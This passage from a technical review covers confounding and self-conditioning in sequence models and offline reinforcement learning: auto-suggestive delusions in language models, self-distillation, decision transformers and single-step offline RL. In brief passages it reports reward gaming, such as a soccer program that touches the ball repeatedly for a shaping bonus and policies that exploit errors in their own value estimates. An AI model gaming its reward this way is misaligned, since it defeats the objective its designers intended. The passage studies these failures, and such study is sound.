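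The delusion and the clinic in the previous section both involve a hidden confounder. For a single decision, they also involve the same error, which is using P(outcome | a) instead of P(outcome | do(a)). This error gives a box a score of 1 instead of ½, and drug A a score of 0.74 instead of 0.50.

The box game differs from the clinic in two ways. The clinic's analyst cannot calculate the right figure from the records because the severity column is missing. In the box game, someone with a complete model, including the hidden variable, can easily calculate ½, but will still get 1 if they enter their own pick as an observation. The delusion also reinforces itself, because the false inference shapes the next action, which then counts as further evidence. A wrong score for drug A leads to bad prescriptions, but the score does not rise with each prescription.

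### The padlock

Douglas and colleagues show how to correct this problem without an expert. The model acts, then trains on its actions and their real outcomes. Because those actions were chosen without the hidden information, the model learns the correct probabilities from the new data. The hidden fact has to be drawn afresh for each attempt, independently of what the model does.

The test used a simulated padlock with 15 switches and a secret 15-bit code. A player flips one switch per turn until the lock opens. Ten bits of the code are the same in every game and the other five are random. The training games came from experts who knew the whole code and never needed more than 15 moves. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, could learn the ten fixed bits from these games but not the five random ones. It could also learn that the lock opens once an expert has finished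 with the last switches.

When this model played, it guessed the last switches and then predicted that the lock would open. The researchers measured this delusion using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the model's predicted probability of success and the true probability. The divergence was 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4. A model would get this value if, for example, it were certain of success when the real chance was one in four. Further training on the model's own attempts, with failures labeled as such, reduced the divergence to 0.177.

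| Model | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Then trained on its own attempts | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Trained on random play only | not given | 0.05% |

The share of locks opened hardly changed. A player who sets the ten known switches and flips each of the other five once tries six of the 32 possible settings, which opens about 19% of locks. Both models were already near that figure. The extra training mostly corrected the model's predictions about its own play. The model also kept what it had learned from the experts, which a model trained without them lacked almost entirely.

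In a smaller version with six switches, the prediction error on the model's own attempts leveled off higher than the error on expert games, as expected, because a guesser's results are harder to predict. Someone comparing only the two error figures might therefore prefer the deluded model. The experiment demonstrates the problem clearly, but in a game built to produce it, so it doesn't show how much the problem matters elsewhere.

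### Language models that build on their own guesses

Douglas and colleagues illustrate how the delusion might look in a chatbot. A language model that cannot identify a paper's author guesses "Maxwell", and the name becomes part of the text it continues. In its training data, people who named an author had usually looked the name up, so the model goes on as if Maxwell's authorship were established.

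To confirm this account, a test has to show that a model's own output shifts its later predictions, and that this happens because the model learned from writers who had information the model lacked. Good evidence now supports the first part.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it reconsider, usually after advice attributed to another model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible. With the answer visible and no advice, it never changed its answer. A model's own answer gives it no new information about the city, so seeing that answer should make no difference. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer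 to a different model.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found behavior closer to the box game. Like the model that expects a prize in whichever box it opened, the models they tested tended to endorse whatever they appeared to have said. The researchers inserted an answer to a multiple-choice question in either the model's own turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Across six open models, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on how they measured it. The gap for GPT-5.2 was 8 to 22 points. They did this for all four options of each question. Only one can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 198% and 315% for answers in the model's turn and between 135%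 and 243% for answers in the user's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its own answer because it would otherwise have produced a different one. This resembles an auto-suggestive delusion, but they did not trace the effect to informed writers. It could have other explanations. For example, people tend to stand by what they have said, and a model could learn this habit from their conversations even if none of them had special knowledge. The study also found that most of the models' miscalibration came from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The example answers in that training may well come from people who knew the facts, but nobody has checked whether this matters.

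Errors also build on each other within a single long answer. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that after a false claim, the next claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in a larger one. Some of this could reflect harder topics, although the comparison used only answers that contained both true and false claims. When Chakrabarti adjusted the models' word choices at risky points, the share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74%, which is stronger evidence that early choices cause later errors. But the adjustment relied on a stronger model's probabilities, so some of that model's knowledge may have entered the answers.

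Other findings fit the theory less well because they are less regular than a single simple mechanism should produce. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) put a "yes" or "no" into a model's earlier turn and measured its answer to a different question. The earlier answer affected the later one, but not always in the same way. When the researchers shifted the models' internal state by a fixed amount in the direction linked to such a commitment, the second answer moved the opposite way for 14 to 49% of questions in three instruction-tuned models, and for 96% in a fourth.

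The theory of auto-suggestive delusion also does little to explain why a model guesses wrongly in the first place, and is better suited to explaining what happens after the guess. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that in 16 to 47% of false answers, the model had given the right answer a probability of at least 0.2 when it committed to the wrong one, so it did not simply lack the information. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the objectives used in training would produce errors even if every training text were true.

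The philosopher Andreea Esanu also warns against confusing the delusion with exposure bias, the buildup of errors when a model trained on human text has to continue its own. In *Scrutinizing the foundations*, Esanu argues that training on human feedback reduces exposure bias without addressing the confounding. This seems too strong, because such training uses the model's own outputs, and Douglas and colleagues prove that real feedback on these removes the delusion. Human ratings may not be good enough feedback, though, since a rater who can't tell that Maxwell is wrong won't correct anything.

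### Teachers that have seen the answer

On-policy self-distillation, a popular training method, creates the gap between expert and learner on purpose. A language model (the student) works through a problem, and a second copy (the teacher) also has the reference solution. At every word of the student's attempt, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next word, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

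This closely resembles the counterfactual signal, because an informed expert comments on actions that an uninformed learner chose. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under one common loss, a student does best by matching the teacher's behavior averaged over everything the teacher might have seen. For the two boxes, the student would correctly choose each with probability ½.

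But the average behavior of people who all know the answer is not always a good guide for someone who doesn't. In a version of the box game where a player can pay a small fee to look through a window, the expert never pays, so the student never learns to, although paying would be its best move. Robert and Qader describe what looks like the same problem in mathematics. Teachers that had seen the solution used fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe", and students that copied them stopped exploring alternatives. Kaur and colleagues, whose work the review treats as central, found that this lowered the accuracy of models trained to reason at length by up to 17%, while models trained only to follow instructions improved.

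Students may also pick up the teacher's confidence. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on science questions in a similar way, and its average stated confidence rose from 90% to 97%. They conclude that the method worsens overconfidence, but their figures are mixed. Accuracy rose from 31% to 49%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed, as it did in every setting in that comparison. The damage was clearer on a tool-use task, where confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A correct answer got a strictly higher confidence than an incorrect one in only 8.5% of pairs, down from 39.6%.

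Their remedy supports the idea that the teacher's information was part of the problem. They let the student attempt each problem several times and replaced its stated confidence with its own success rate. On the tool-use task, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 32 points to about −1, with no loss of accuracy. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that agents trained by informed teachers did not leak more of the teachers' private information as training went on, so not every such method teaches students to act on things they cannot know.

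### Scoring a blind program by an expert's results

Suppose engineers train a model to predict outcomes from the expert's games and use its predictions as the reward for a new program that cannot see θ. The model gives both boxes a score of 1, but each is worth ½ on average to the new program. If the program can also take a guaranteed 0.7, and the model scores that option correctly, it will still open a box and average 0.2 less per game than if it had taken the guaranteed reward. If it must pick the right box five times in a row to succeed, the predicted reward is still 1, but it will succeed in an average of one game in 32.

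Correcting for later choices, as fitted Q evaluation does, would leave the 1 unchanged because nobody acts after the box is open. A score can contain both this error and the inherited one. Asking a sequence model for the actions that go with a high final score does not avoid the problem either. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is itself an action, and the model would treat that choice as evidence that the world is favorable.

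A reward model trained on an informed expert's records overrates actions that the expert uses mostly in favorable cases and underrates those used mostly in unfavorable ones. In the confounded clinic, the doctors gave drug B mostly to severely ill patients, so the model would score a program that cannot see severity too high for choosing drug A and too low for choosing drug B.

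## Sequence models that expect weaker play to follow

In the box game, the model errs because the expert had information that the model lacked. A sequence model can also choose badly when it has all the information the recorded players had. If those players followed a good opening with poor moves, the model treats the opening as poor, even if the model would play perfectly afterward. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. It is the simplest form of the error from the two-drug clinic, because nothing in the environment is hidden and the records can cover every action.

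### Three cards

In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds gives a reward of 1. Opening with a heart gives a reward of 1 half the time, whatever the player chooses next. Opening with a diamond and choosing a heart later gives 0. The best plan is therefore to choose a diamond every round.

Suppose the training data come from players who choose every card at random. In eight games, we would expect them to open with a diamond four times and win one of those games, and to open with a heart four times and win two. Only a third of the wins would then start with a diamond.

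To make a sequence model play well, engineers often put a marker for "win" at the start of the sequence and have the model predict the moves that follow. In this game, a perfect predictor will open with a heart two-thirds of the time. When it opens with a diamond, it always wins, because every winner who opened that way played two more diamonds. A diamond opening is worth 1 for this model, but how often the model chooses it reflects the random players' success rate of ¼ after that opening.

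A few experts in the data may not be enough to fix this. If one player in ten is an expert who always plays three diamonds and the rest play at random, a diamond opening wins 39% of the time, compared with 50% for a heart. A diamond opening has the higher win rate only if more than one player in five is an expert.

### Repeating the update

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a winner took action a in state s:

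P(a | s, win) = π(a | s) · Q^π(s, a) / V^π(s)

Conditioning on success multiplies each action's probability by its Q-value under the current policy, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For the diamond opening, this gives ½ × ¼ ÷ ⅜ = ⅓.

As with delusions, Douglas and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on its own games, here conditioning on winning each time. After the first round, the model always wins when it opens with a diamond, so Q is 1 for a diamond and ½ for a heart. Each further round doubles the odds of opening with a diamond.

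| Rounds of conditioning | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random play) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| 5 | 8/9 | 17/18 |

The first round raises the win rate from 3/8 to 2/3, even though it makes the best opening, a diamond, less common. All of the improvement comes from the second and third cards. If the model had still opened with a diamond half the time, it would have won 3/4 of its games.

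Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this update leads to an optimal policy under certain assumptions. The first policy must give every action some chance in every state, the game must have a finite horizon and finitely many states and actions, and the only reward must be a win or a loss at the end. The model must also predict its own games perfectly.

The three-card game strictly needs one more rule, because nobody who plays a diamond and then a heart ever wins, so "what winners do next" is undefined after those two cards. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, treat such hopeless states as the end of the game. They prove that the policy's value approaches the best possible using only actions the first policy sometimes took, even in random environments and with rewards received along the way. The same update was already known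 as reward-weighted regression, and Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, had proved that it converges when all rewards are positive.

The old players' habits can still have a permanent effect. Suppose a heart opening always won. The first round would cut the chance of a diamond opening from 1/2 to 1/5, because random players usually fail to win after it. From then on both openings would always win, so the chance would stay at 1/5. Douglas and colleagues conclude in their proof that equally good actions keep their original proportions, which is wrong in this case, although the final policy is still optimal.

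Convergence can also be very slow. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an example with two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If the policy initially chooses each equally often, one round raises its success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, or 1% of the possible gain. It would take 110 rounds to choose the better option 90% of the time. For discounted problems with many steps, Brun and Sun's limit on the number of rounds is a power of 1/ε, where ε is the remaining shortfall, and the exponent can be arbitrarily large. Standard methods such as value iteration need a number of rounds proportional only to log(1/ε).

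A finite sample makes the problem worse. In a 20-card version of the game, only one random game in 1,048,576 consists entirely of diamonds. With perfect prediction, the first round of conditioning would cut the chance of a diamond opening to about one in 262,000, and it would take 18 more rounds to get back to 1/2. A sample of 10,000 games would probably contain no all-diamond game. The model would then learn that winners never open with a diamond, and further conditioning could not raise the chance of that opening.

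### Tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested the remedy on tic-tac-toe. They trained a small transformer with 2.7 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games, most of which contain many bad moves. They then conditioned it on winning and had it play an opponent that moved at random. A win scored 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. They trained the model further on 10,000 of its own games, then repeated this with the improved model. The table shows averages over four repetitions of the whole experiment.

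| Model | Moving first | Moving second |
|---|---|---|
| Not conditioned on winning | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| After one round on its own games | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| After two rounds | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Conditioned on winning | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After one round on its own games | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Similar training in the padlock game mostly corrected the model's predictions, but here it improved the play itself. Nearly all of the gain came in the first round. The conditioned model also got better at moving second, although it moved first in every game used for the further training.

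The experiment was small, and the result was still far from perfect play, which never loses at tic-tac-toe. The experiment also counted a draw as half a point, while the theorem allows only wins and losses.

It is less clear that the model improved because it became more coherent. Douglas and colleagues measure incoherence by the KL divergence between the model's policy conditioned on winning and its unconditioned policy. When the model moved first, the divergence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which establishes only that incoherence vanishes in the limit. But the further training also gave the model practice against a random opponent, and there was no comparison model with equal practice on other games, so some of the improvement may have come from that practice.

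### Asking for a particular return

A decision transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, conditions on a numerical return instead of a win. During training, it learns to predict each recorded action from what had happened so far and the return the agent went on to collect. To run one, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an engineer sets a target return, carries out the action the model predicts, subtracts the reward received from the target, and repeats. The model may imitate mediocre behavior if the initial target is too low, and the training data may contain no returns like the target if it is too high.

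Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the resulting policy as

P(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P_β(g | s, a) / P_β(g | s)

where g is the target. The Q-value in the earlier formula has become the probability of getting exactly g. The data-collecting policy β still makes all the later choices. In the three-card game, a decision transformer with a target of 1 opens with a diamond a third of the time, as before. It normally stops there, too. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, describe a decision transformer as essentially one round of a method that others repeat.

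One round is enough in some environments. If a heart opening always paid 0.5, instead of paying 1 half the time, only all-diamond games would return 1. A model with a target of 1 would then play three diamonds immediately, because the target would exclude every game with poor later moves.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a general version of this under three conditions:

- The target return occurs in the data with probability at least α from every starting state.
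- The environment is nearly deterministic, so each step departs from its usual result with probability at most ε.
- The target falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there are H steps, the average return then falls short of the target by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

In a fully deterministic environment, ε is 0 and the model achieves the target, so setting the target to the best possible return gives optimal play if that return occurs in the data. A little randomness can make the guarantee useless. With ten steps, ε at 1% and α at 10%, the formula only limits the shortfall to 12, and no return can exceed 10. Real performance may be much better than this limit, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give examples that come close to it.

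### High returns that came from luck

If chance affects the outcome, some recorded agents will have reached a high return through bad decisions. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions. One is a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, and the other always pays 10. Every agent in the data that got 100 took the gamble, so a model given a target return of 100 will always gamble and earn 1 on average.

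This error differs from predictor-policy incoherence because there is no later choice involved. It comes from the choice of goal. Conditioning on a return of 100 maximizes the chance of getting 100, and the gamble is the best way to do that, so repeating the update doesn't help.

Lowering the target to 10 would fix this example, but a lower target is not always enough. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game with a safe action that always returns 1 and two gambles. One gamble returns 1 half the time but loses enough the other half to average −2.5. The data-collecting policy takes all three actions equally often, so among the games that return 1, it took the safe action in two-thirds and this gamble in one-third. A model that copies the actions in those games earns −0.17 on average, however much data it has.

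In another example, from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, no target return works in a single round of training, but repetition helps. With illustrative numbers, a good action returns 1 with probability 0.99 and a bad one with probability 0.01, and both otherwise return 0. The recorded agent takes the good action only 1% of the time. Successes are therefore equally common after each action, so a model with a target of 1 chooses between them at random. If the model is retrained on its own games with the same target, it chooses the good action 99% of the time after the second round.

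Russo turns returns into successes without rewarding luck by rescaling each return to lie between 0 and 1 and counting the game as a success with that probability. In Yang and colleagues' example, the sure 10 counts as a success 10% of the time and the gamble 1% of the time. One round then raises the chance of choosing the sure 10 from 50% to 91%.

Counting only returns above a threshold as successes can speed up learning, but it is riskier. Russo illustrates this with 100 options, where 99 have widely varying returns that average 0.5 and one reliably returns about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds pick out the reliable option faster than the rescaled returns do, but very high thresholds favor the most volatile options and leave the average return lower than before.

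Luck matters less when language models write text, because adding a chosen word always produces the same longer text. A model can therefore reproduce a successful answer exactly by choosing the same words. Russo points out that several ways of training language models on their own successful answers are forms of success conditioning. One round of such training still scores an early word by how well the old model usually finished after it.

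### Repairs

Paster and colleagues' fix, ESPER, conditions the model on an average return instead of the return of a single game. It groups the recorded games by what the agents did. A second network predicts the next state, and ESPER adjusts the groups until knowing a game's group no longer improves that prediction, so the groups carry no information about luck. ESPER then labels each game with its group's average return and trains the model on those labels.

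In the three-card game, ideal groups would separate all-diamond games, which average 1, from heart openings, which average 0.5. A target of 1 would then produce three diamonds in a single round. Grouping by behavior can therefore correct for both luck and the old players' later mistakes, as long as the data contain some good play.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a decision transformer and with CQL, a method that learns values. The best possible average in each game is 1.0.

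| Game | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

They ran each method only three times per game, but ESPER's lead over the decision transformer was large throughout.

Yang and colleagues object that ESPER ignores randomness in rewards and can blend two very different behaviors that have the same average return. Their method conditions on a learned summary of the agent's future behavior and penalizes any information in that summary about future rewards or states that the agent could not control. To act, the model draws many possible summaries, estimates the average return for each, and follows the one with the highest estimate.

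Decision transformers also generally can't combine the good part of one recorded game with the good part of another. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give an example with three recorded games that return 80, 81 and 75. Setting the target to 81 reproduces the second game, although combining actions from different games would earn more. To fix this, they reset the target at every step to the best return in the data from that point on. This corrects for poor earlier or later moves in a recorded game, but in its basic form it can set the target to a return that came from luck, such as the best recorded return of 100 in Yang and colleagues' gamble.

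Liu and colleagues also describe an earlier method, QDT, that replaces the recorded returns with values from a Q-function learned for the best possible policy. This targets the inherited error directly but loses some of the simplicity that made decision transformers attractive.

Even with these repairs, the ordinary version is not safe to use everywhere. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists near-determinism and good data coverage among the ordinary version's requirements. Some recent work on decision transformers has little to do with luck or later mistakes. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026), for example, makes the useful finding that feeding in the whole history of targets is unnecessary and harms performance.

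### Why some repeated methods stop improving

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict the convergence theorem. It shows that in random environments, methods that repeatedly train on their own attempts can fail to reach the best policy and can even make an optimal policy worse.

These methods relabel each attempt with the goal the agent actually reached, so even failed attempts can be used for training. If an agent aims for place 1 but ends up at place 0 by accident, the attempt becomes an example of how to reach place 0. However, relabeling mixes together actions that agents chose for different goals.

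In Štrupl and colleagues' example, there are two places and two actions. Each action leads to its own place with probability 0.6 and to the other with probability 0.4, and both goals are equally common. The best policy always takes the action that matches the goal and succeeds 60% of the time. Even if the agent starts with this policy, it takes each action half the time, averaged over both goals. Among the attempts that ended at place 0, 60% used action 0. After relabeling, the agent therefore takes the matching action only 60% of the time, and its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. It still takes each action half the time on average, so the next round produces the same policy. Although the paper's title uses the word "diverge", the policy in this example converges to a suboptimal one.

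The theorem covers a different procedure, which keeps one definition of success and discards the failures. If the agent always aims for place 0 and learns only from attempts that got there, each round multiplies the odds of the right action by 1.5. Starting from 0.50, that action's probability rises to 0.60, 0.69, 0.77 and 0.84, and approaches 1. The tic-tac-toe model fits this case because Douglas and colleagues always conditioned it on winning when it played.

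Relabeling does little harm if actions nearly always have the intended effect. If each action in the example led to its own place 99% of the time, the success rate would settle at 98.02%, compared with the best possible rate of 99%. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues proved more generally in 2025 that these methods are nearly optimal when the environment is close enough to deterministic. This helps explain why they have worked well on many robot and game benchmarks.

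## Optimizing an estimate made under old behavior

Repeatedly training a model on its own wins works because every round measures how the improved model does. Many engineers instead estimate Q^β once, from old records, and train a new policy against it. How much harm this does depends on how the training uses the estimate. In the two-drug clinic, one way of using Q^β leads to 50 recoveries in every 100 patients, another leads to 90, and a third can do worse than the recorded doctors, even though every estimate is exactly right for those doctors.

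The values at both the follow-up and the first prescription matter here. After drug A, Q^β is 0.9 for adjusting the dose and 0.1 for leaving it alone, and V^β is 0.30. After drug B, all three values are 0.5. Before the first prescription, V^β is 0.40.

### Taking the action with the highest score

A greedy policy chooses the action with the highest Q^β in every state. In the clinic it prescribes B, and it would adjust the dose for any patient on A. Its recovery rate is 0.50, compared with 0.40 for the doctors.

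With exact estimates, a greedy policy never does worse than β. This follows from the policy improvement theorem, which holds for any policy π, greedy or not:

if Q^β(s, π(s)) ≥ V^β(s) in every state s, then V^π(s) ≥ V^β(s) in every state s

To see why, suppose π makes only the next decision and β makes all the later ones. By assumption, this is at least as good as leaving every decision to β. If π also makes the second decision, its choice is again at least as good as β's, so the value cannot fall. Repeating this step gives every decision to π without lowering the value.

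The theorem doesn't establish how much better π could have been. In the clinic, the greedy policy still falls short of the 0.90 it would get with drug A.

Policy iteration removes this loss by calculating Q for the new policy and acting greedily again. In the clinic, the second round gives A a value of 0.9, so the program switches to A. If the records leave out the follow-up decisions, the clinic needs new data to calculate the new Q. The greedy policy won't produce data about A because it gives B to every new patient. If the clinic keeps giving A to one patient in ten and lets the program handle the follow-up, about 90% of those patients will recover, compared with half of those given B, and the next round will choose A.

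Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, propose moving only part of the way to the greedy policy in each round, by following it with probability α at every decision and the old policy otherwise. With α at one half, the clinic gives A to 25% of patients and adjusts the dose for 62.5% of those. A is then worth 0.60, so the next greedy policy prescribes it. The half step also has a slightly higher immediate recovery rate than the full step, 0.525 against 0.50.

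They advise caution mainly because real estimates contain errors. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values are on the same scale, and the estimated values are off by at most ε, a full greedy step can lower performance by as much as 2γε / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the drop can reach 0.38. This is a worst case, but it shows that the theorem's guarantee depends heavily on accurate estimates.

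### Scoring the improvement over the old policy

Suppose the program instead receives the advantage A^β as its reward at each step and learns to maximize the total over both decisions.

| Course of treatment | First step | Follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then adjust | −0.10 | +0.60 | +0.50 |
| A, then leave the dose | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| B, then either | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |

The program now prescribes A because the larger gain at the second step outweighs the small loss at the first. Each total is the course's true recovery rate minus the doctors' rate of 0.40.

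This holds for any policy. Without discounting, the advantage of an action is on average

A^β(s_t, a_t) = r_t + V^β(s_{t+1}) − V^β(s_t)

When these terms are added up over a whole course of events, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The value after the last step is zero. Only the rewards and the starting value remain:

average total of A^β under π = V^π(s₁) − V^β(s₁)

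Kakade and Langford proved a discounted version of this identity, called the performance difference lemma. The old doctors' habits still affect each score, but over a whole course they only subtract the same 0.40 from every plan, so they can't change which plan is best. The program does have to optimize the total, because if it maximizes only the immediate advantage, it follows the greedy policy again and prescribes B.

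The average also has to be over the states that π reaches. Kakade and Langford warn against using the old policy's states instead, and the clinic example shows why. Half of the old doctors' patients are on A at the follow-up. Averaged over these patients, "A, then adjust" scores −0.10 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.20, while the greedy policy, which prescribes B but would adjust the dose after A, scores 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.40. The greedy policy is worse, but it scores twice as high because it gets credit for adjusting doses of A, which its own patients would never take.

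### Why differences are safe and other bonuses are not

The advantage is closely related to potential-based shaping, which Li and colleagues used in the hallway example. If the potential is V^β, the shaped reward equals the advantage on average. (With discounting, the shaping term multiplies the new state's potential by γ.) Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that it also preserves the ranking of all other policies by return. In tasks with a fixed end, Li and colleagues require the potential to be zero there, because otherwise a program could keep the bonus for reaching a promising state even if it then failed.

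Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment unless one assumes more about the environment. Kevin Murphy gives the example of a soccer program that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a simulated bicycle that earned a bonus for moving toward its goal and learned to ride in circles. With a potential, the bicycle would have lost reward for moving away again, so a full circle would have earned no net bonus.

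A shaped program still receives the true outcomes even if its potential is badly wrong, but a program that receives only learned advantages has no true outcomes to correct their errors. Suppose a model values adjusting the dose after A at 0.4 instead of 0.9 but gets everything else right. The total for "A, then adjust" falls from 0.50 to 0, and the program prescribes B. With shaping, the program would have received the true outcomes, in which nine in ten of these patients recover. Learned advantages therefore have to be right wherever the new policy goes, including situations the old policy seldom reached.

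The choice of reference policy matters too. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), which concerns rewards learned from human choices, proves that using the advantage under the *best* policy as a reward preserves the set of best policies. This reward also makes planning ahead unnecessary, because the best action always scores 0 and every mistake scores less. In the clinic, A scores 0 at the first step and B scores −0.40, so even a program that looks only at the immediate score would choose A, which it would not do with the advantage under β.

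### Adding up the values themselves

If the program receives Q^β itself as the reward at each step and maximizes the sum, it counts the same expected recovery repeatedly. "A, then adjust" scores 0.30 + 0.90 = 1.20, although no patient can recover more than once. B followed by one check-up scores 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00, so the program still ranks the two courses correctly, but only because both are short.

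Suppose three check-ups can follow B, and none of them changes the patient's chance of recovery. Each one therefore still scores 0.50, which brings B's total to 2.00, higher than A's.

| Training objective | A, then adjust | B | Choice | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Q^β at each step | 0.30 | 0.50 | B | 0.50 |
| Sum of advantages | 0.50 | 0.10 | A | 0.90 |
| Sum of Q^β, with three idle steps after B | 1.20 | 2.00 | B | 0.50 |

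The top and bottom rows have the same recovery rate, but maximizing the sum of Q^β doesn't guarantee any minimum recovery rate. If a rarely used third drug cured 20% of patients and allowed ten idle check-ups, its eleven steps would total 2.20, so the program would prescribe it to everyone and cure half as many patients as the doctors did. A greedy policy would never choose this drug. Summing the advantage instead also avoids the problem, because idle steps score 0.

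Some methods for training language models on step-by-step scores add up values this way. More accurate estimates would not help in this example, since every number is already correct.

### One greedy step on robot benchmarks

A single greedy step often works well in practice, even though the greedy policy gave up a lot of reward in the clinic. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested such a step on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots. They trained one model to imitate the recorded policy and another to estimate its Q^β. They then improved the policy once, keeping it close to the recorded behavior so that it would not choose actions with little data. They compared this with methods that repeatedly estimate the new policy's value and improve the policy again.

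The best of three versions of the single step beat the best published result from a group of repeated methods on 10 of 16 datasets. D4RL scores run from about 0 for random behavior to about 100 for an expert. On mixed-quality records from a two-legged walking robot, the best single-step version scored 71.6, compared with 26.7 for the best repeated method.

Differences in implementation can affect a comparison between the best of several methods on each side. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore also ran one, five and many improvement steps with the same code and the same penalty for straying from the data. The table shows some of the results.

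| Robot | Quality of the records | One step | Five steps | Many small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Cheetah | Medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Hopper | Medium and expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| Hopper | Random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |
| Cheetah | Random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |

Repetition should help in theory, as it does in the clinic. It fails here largely because the policy learns to exploit errors in its own value estimates. If the estimate is off by ε(s, a) at each step, then

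estimated Q^π = true Q^π + expected sum of the errors along π's course

Training treats the model's errors as if they were extra reward. Each round moves the policy toward actions that the model overrates, which tend to be those with little data, and the next round spreads those errors to earlier states. New data would correct them, but these methods reuse the same records. Estimating Q^β, the value of continuing to follow the behavior policy β, avoids much of this problem because the records include the actions β took next.

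In a small grid world, the best number of improvement steps depended on the recorded policy. One corner reliably gives a reward of 1, while squares along two walls give −0.5 on average with a lot of noise. With 100 recorded episodes, a few of the bad squares look good by chance. When the recorded policy headed for the good corner a fifth of the time and otherwise moved at random, one improvement step gave the best result. When it headed away from that corner instead, several steps did much better than one. These records covered the noisy squares more thoroughly, and the recorded policy reached the good corner less often, so its Q^β gave less information about how to get there.

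This fits the two-drug clinic, where one greedy step would reach 0.90 if the doctors adjusted more than half the doses. A robot that moves at random usually fails to follow up a good first move, and the single step did worst on random data. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed better episodes into the random cheetah data, surprisingly few were needed for one step to overtake the repeated methods. They have no general theory of when this happens.

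Each method's settings were chosen by testing policies in the simulator, which a hospital could not do with patients. But this tuning probably favored the repeated methods, because the single step was less sensitive to its settings.

Two other groups reached similar conclusions the same year. Goo and Niekum (2021), in *You Only Evaluate Once*, got competitive results on part of D4RL from one evaluation of the recorded policy. They had to lower the estimated values of unrecorded actions, because otherwise their model's estimates barely depended on the action. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, outperformed other offline methods on a set of Atari games with a similar approach, but noted that a single step does not guarantee the best policy.

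### Several smaller steps against the same estimate

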